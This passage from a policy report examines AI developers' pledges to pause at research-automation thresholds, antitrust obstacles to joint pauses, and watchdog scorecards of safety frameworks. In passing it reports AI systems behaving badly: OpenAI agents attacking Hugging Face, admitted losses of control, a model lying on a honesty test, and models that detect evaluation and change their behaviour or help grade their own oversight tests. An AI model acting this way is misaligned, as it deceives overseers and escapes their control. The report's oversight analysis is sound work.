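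The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public support for the same idea from several executives is weaker evidence than a contract or a secret meeting, and the companies kept releasing new models that autumn. A company that decides on its own to pause avoids this problem because it has made no agreement. The law causes the most difficulty for the conditional promises that developers prefer, because "we will stop if you do" invites a rival to agree.

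A company could face a much larger penalty for pausing with its rivals than for breaking its own pledge to pause. Suppose a joint six-month pause deprived ten million subscribers of improvements worth $5 a month to each of them. They would lose $300 million, and American law triples the damages in private antitrust cases, bringing the total to $900 million. By comparison, a developer that broke its own framework would owe California at most $1 million per violation.

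Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Sacks's worry about a cartel is reasonable, since a broad waiver could let the leading companies fix prices or keep out smaller rivals in the name of safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

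Antitrust guidance might be enough to let developers coordinate a pause, since the Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Developers could submit a plan limited to a research-automation threshold, the measurements that trigger it and the inspectors who check it, with no discussion of prices or customers. A favorable answer would not stop private lawsuits, but it would make them harder to win. Signatories to the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a voluntary accord cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

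### Which pressures have changed something

None of these pressures is known to have made a company stop at a research-automation threshold. The table ranks them by the changes outsiders can document and puts antitrust law last because it works against joint pauses.

| Rank | Source of pressure | Clearest change so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State laws and investigations | Companies must publish and follow frameworks; OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control |
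| 2 | Employees | Coxon's resignation drew attention to the danger days before industry leaders called for a slowdown |
| 3 | Investors and securities law | Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, probably in part because of legal risk |
| 4 | The White House accord | Six companies accepted outside audits in principle |
| 5 | Customers | No visible loss for Anthropic after it withdrew its pledge |
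| 6 | Antitrust law | Subscribers sued over public support for a slowdown |

Employees have the most power of these groups, as OpenAI's staff showed when they overturned a board decision in five days. They could use that power to support a pledge. For example, OpenAI's researchers could publicly promise to resign if the company breaks its halt clause, with the promise taking effect only once 300 of them had signed, so that nobody had to go first. They would need to do this soon, while the company still depends on them to build its automated researcher.

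## What watchdogs and scorecards have found

Outsiders can punish a company for weakening or breaking a pledge only if they notice. Safety frameworks are long and companies revise them often, so few employees, customers or officials keep track of every clause. Several nonprofits and academics do this for them by scoring the frameworks or listing promises that companies appear to have broken. The scores help readers compare what companies have written, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a company would pause.

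### Twelve frameworks and their promises to halt

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and scored wording such as "we will" higher than "we may consider".

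Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. For example, companies lost marks for not stating what probability of catastrophe they would accept, and none of them states one. A company that adopted the best clause from any of the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of them could improve considerably by copying what others have already written.

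One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has a clear policy of pausing development when it cannot achieve the safeguards it requires, until it can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50 per cent, which on SaferAI's scale means important gaps remain. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, got 25 per cent or less.

The four leaders lost marks for different reasons. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training and mentioned withdrawing a model as a last resort, but its language about released models was weaker. Meta's promise to stop was clear but applied only to dangers that its model uniquely enabled. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risk was material and unjustifiable.

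SaferAI gave xAI's "may" the same score as OpenAI's promise, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule about discretionary language. Neither Meta nor xAI had a threshold for automated AI research, a difference that matters more here and that the equal scores don't reflect. Anthropic's 50 per cent is also out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 of the RSP and the company withdrew its pause pledge after SaferAI had finished scoring.

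On AI research, Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI with one of the few thresholds that contain numbers, its fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but version 3 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The researchers lowered Google DeepMind's score for this and other vaguer definitions, and found no clear justification for the changes.

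They also found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Measures against losing control of a model had a median score of 6 per cent. Both the promise and the measures are among the things a company would most need to show outsiders that it could safely resume after a pause.

SaferAI is not a neutral party. It helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third, with 24 per cent, and Simeon Campos, one of the study's authors, called RSPs "risk management done wrong" in 2023. But the authors disclosed their work for G42 and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

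### Promises to the White House

A framework's score does not show whether the company follows it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a general record of kept promises. It examines eight commitments that companies began making to the American government in July 2023, such as testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights.

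Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, Apple lowest with 13, and the average was 53. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored at least 60.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Of the 16 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. A company that pauses at the research-automation threshold gains little if somebody steals its model and carries on.

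A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many promises the companies kept. But a company could also get full marks for something it would have done anyway, such as testing its own models.

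None of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything. Most cost far less than a pause would, and some, such as research on AI for detecting cancer, might even be profitable. A good score is weak evidence that a company would keep a promise as expensive as a pause. But if the public cannot tell whether companies kept nearly half of these easier commitments, it has little reason to take a pledge to pause on trust.

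### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. It was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

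The index's main finding about halting is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause alone. This groups together quite different changes. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. The index criticizes OpenAI's framework for letting the company adjust requirements in response to competitors, but OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level still stands.

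One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research by themselves, while xAI had provided no data on this ability. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so a model could have been speeding up the company's research before that testing was complete. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks.

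The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, so it is grading companies that rejected its own proposal. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute's views also affect its indicators, one of which is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company with excellent safeguards could lose marks for disagreeing with that policy. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

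These objections apply more to how harsh the grades are than to how the leading companies rank. SaferAI used a different method and also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

### Withdrawing a pledge without losing a grade

Anthropic's safety grade did not fall after it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, although it should have if ratings made pledges harder to abandon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered evidence up to 8 November 2025, gave Anthropic a C+, and the company received a C+ again in July 2026. OpenAI had kept its halt clause, but its grade fell from a C+ to a C.

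Anthropic also got a B− for its safety framework, the highest grade of the nine companies. But one reviewer judged that its retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse it.

The grading method explains much of this. The overall grade is the average of six area grades. Anthropic's average was 2.66, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If the reviewers had cut the framework grade by two whole letters for the withdrawal, from B− to D−, the average would have fallen by 2/6, or 0.33, to 2.33, and Anthropic would still have had a C+.

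SaferAI's total would hardly have moved either. If its 65 criteria counted equally, a company that went from 50 per cent to zero on the halting criterion would lose less than one percentage point overall. SaferAI weights some criteria more heavily, but even if the halting criterion had four times the average weight, the loss would be about three points.

The reviewers may have had good reasons for leniency. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI noted, and the index gives it credit for the outside reviews of its risk reports. A broad rating ought to reward such things, but this lets a company replace one demanding promise with several easier practices and keep its grade. A scorecard could help by discouraging companies from rewriting their pledges, though this one apparently did very little to discourage it.

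### Groups that track single promises

Watchdogs that track one promise at a time avoid the problem of averaging. The Midas Project began by tracking the commitments that sixteen companies had made around the Seoul summit. In February 2025, when the companies' frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of SaferAI's study, but Mistral and five other signatories still had not.

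The group now records changes and apparent violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes several of its findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. A later xAI model lied 49 per cent of the time.

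That case is particularly relevant to pause pledges because xAI's rule was clear, with a number, a named test and a definite consequence, yet the company found a way around it within a week. A precise threshold makes a workaround easy to see but can't prevent it if the company also decides when the threshold applies.

In February 2026 Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked for them, the company first pointed to its evaluations of the older model. It later said that it had also done further tests, and that these confirmed the new mode was safe to launch.

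The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for hacking, raised a similar question of interpretation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the watchdog read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

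OpenAI's tests suggested that the model could not do so, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, rejected OpenAI's defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and thought the company should have followed the framework or changed it before the release. OpenAI may have read the wording honestly, but it chose the reading that did not require extra safeguards for a model it was about to sell. OpenAI's halt clause for automated research is at least as open to interpretation.

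Watchtower's finding about Anthropic concerns the Frontier Compliance Framework, a little-noticed document separate from the company's RSP. Anthropic published it shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, in order to comply with that law. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises stayed in the RSP. California would therefore probably have struggled to enforce Anthropic's pause pledge as part of its legal framework, even if the company had never withdrawn it.

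In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Midas Project's founder said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models involved had reached the Critical level for hacking. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards before continuing. Within about two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra.

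No other watchdog complaint has come so close to preceding a halt under a company's own framework. The complaint probably had little to do with the halt, because the attack and OpenAI's tests gave the company much stronger reasons to stop. But the watchdogs asked the right question before OpenAI answered it publicly.

AI Lab Watch seems to have stopped. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone and scored companies on how well they were working to prevent catastrophes. When the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, the site's latest update was from 15 September 2025. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its halt clause needs a watchdog that will still be working when the company builds its automated researcher, and a project that depends on one person can't be relied on to last that long.

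### Whether scores predict conduct

The table compares the main ratings of the five developers whose frameworks matter most here.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Same study: putting development on hold | Future of Life Institute: overall | Wang and colleagues: White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | C+ | At least 60% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C | 83% |
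| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | C | At least 60% (Google) |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | D+ | At least 60% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | F | Did not sign |

The raters disagree most visibly about xAI, which shares the top score for halting but fails the AI Safety Index. Both results are defensible, because SaferAI scored only the text of the company's framework, while the institute's experts also considered its products and safety work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overrate a company that does little of what it promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results.

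SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta because they assess different things. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework describes specific dangers in more detail. AI Lab Watch, which also counted safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

The pauses of 2026 allow a rough test of whether a high score predicts restraint. Of these five companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have paused or delayed work on new models for safety reasons that year, and they took the top two places in both general ratings. If scores were unrelated to restraint, the two companies that paused would be the top two by chance about one time in ten.

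That is encouraging, but two other explanations are just as plausible. Both companies had serious incidents that summer, which gave them reasons to pause unrelated to their frameworks. They also publish more than their rivals, which raises their scores and makes their pauses easier to discover, so the highest ratings may simply have gone to the most open companies.

Openness may also become less useful as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including court oversight of sentencing software, American rules for medical devices, and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. It rates each from "strong" to "failing" on six questions, such as whether anyone outside has enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system. Rost considers the voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design.

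With sentencing software, the main obstacle is a trade secret, which a court could remove by ordering the company to disclose how the software works. Disclosure helps much less when a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, or when the model is part of the process meant to govern it. A company that automates its research could easily end up using its own models to help write and grade the tests that determine whether it has to pause.

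Rost devised the framework and was the only analyst to assign ratings. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether oversight weakens because the AI is more capable or because the rules are badly designed. The distinction matters for pause pledges because companies could fix badly designed rules today.

### Whether a rating has changed a policy

No company is publicly known to have added or restored a pause pledge because of a rating. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had answered it. But answering a survey is a small step, and xAI, which took part in earlier editions, declined this time.

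Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, helped by a more detailed framework. But the institute observes that several companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and those deadlines are a simpler explanation than a wish for better grades. Anthropic has not followed the institute's recommendation to restore the pause pledge.

Raters could make their scores matter more by grading promises to halt separately, alongside the overall grade. They could also keep a withdrawn promise on the scorecard for two years, with the date and the company's reasons. SaferAI could do this immediately, since it has already scored Anthropic's old pledge at 50 per cent and would only need to add the new score beside it. For automated research, raters could also record when a company said it had reached its threshold and what it stopped doing afterwards.
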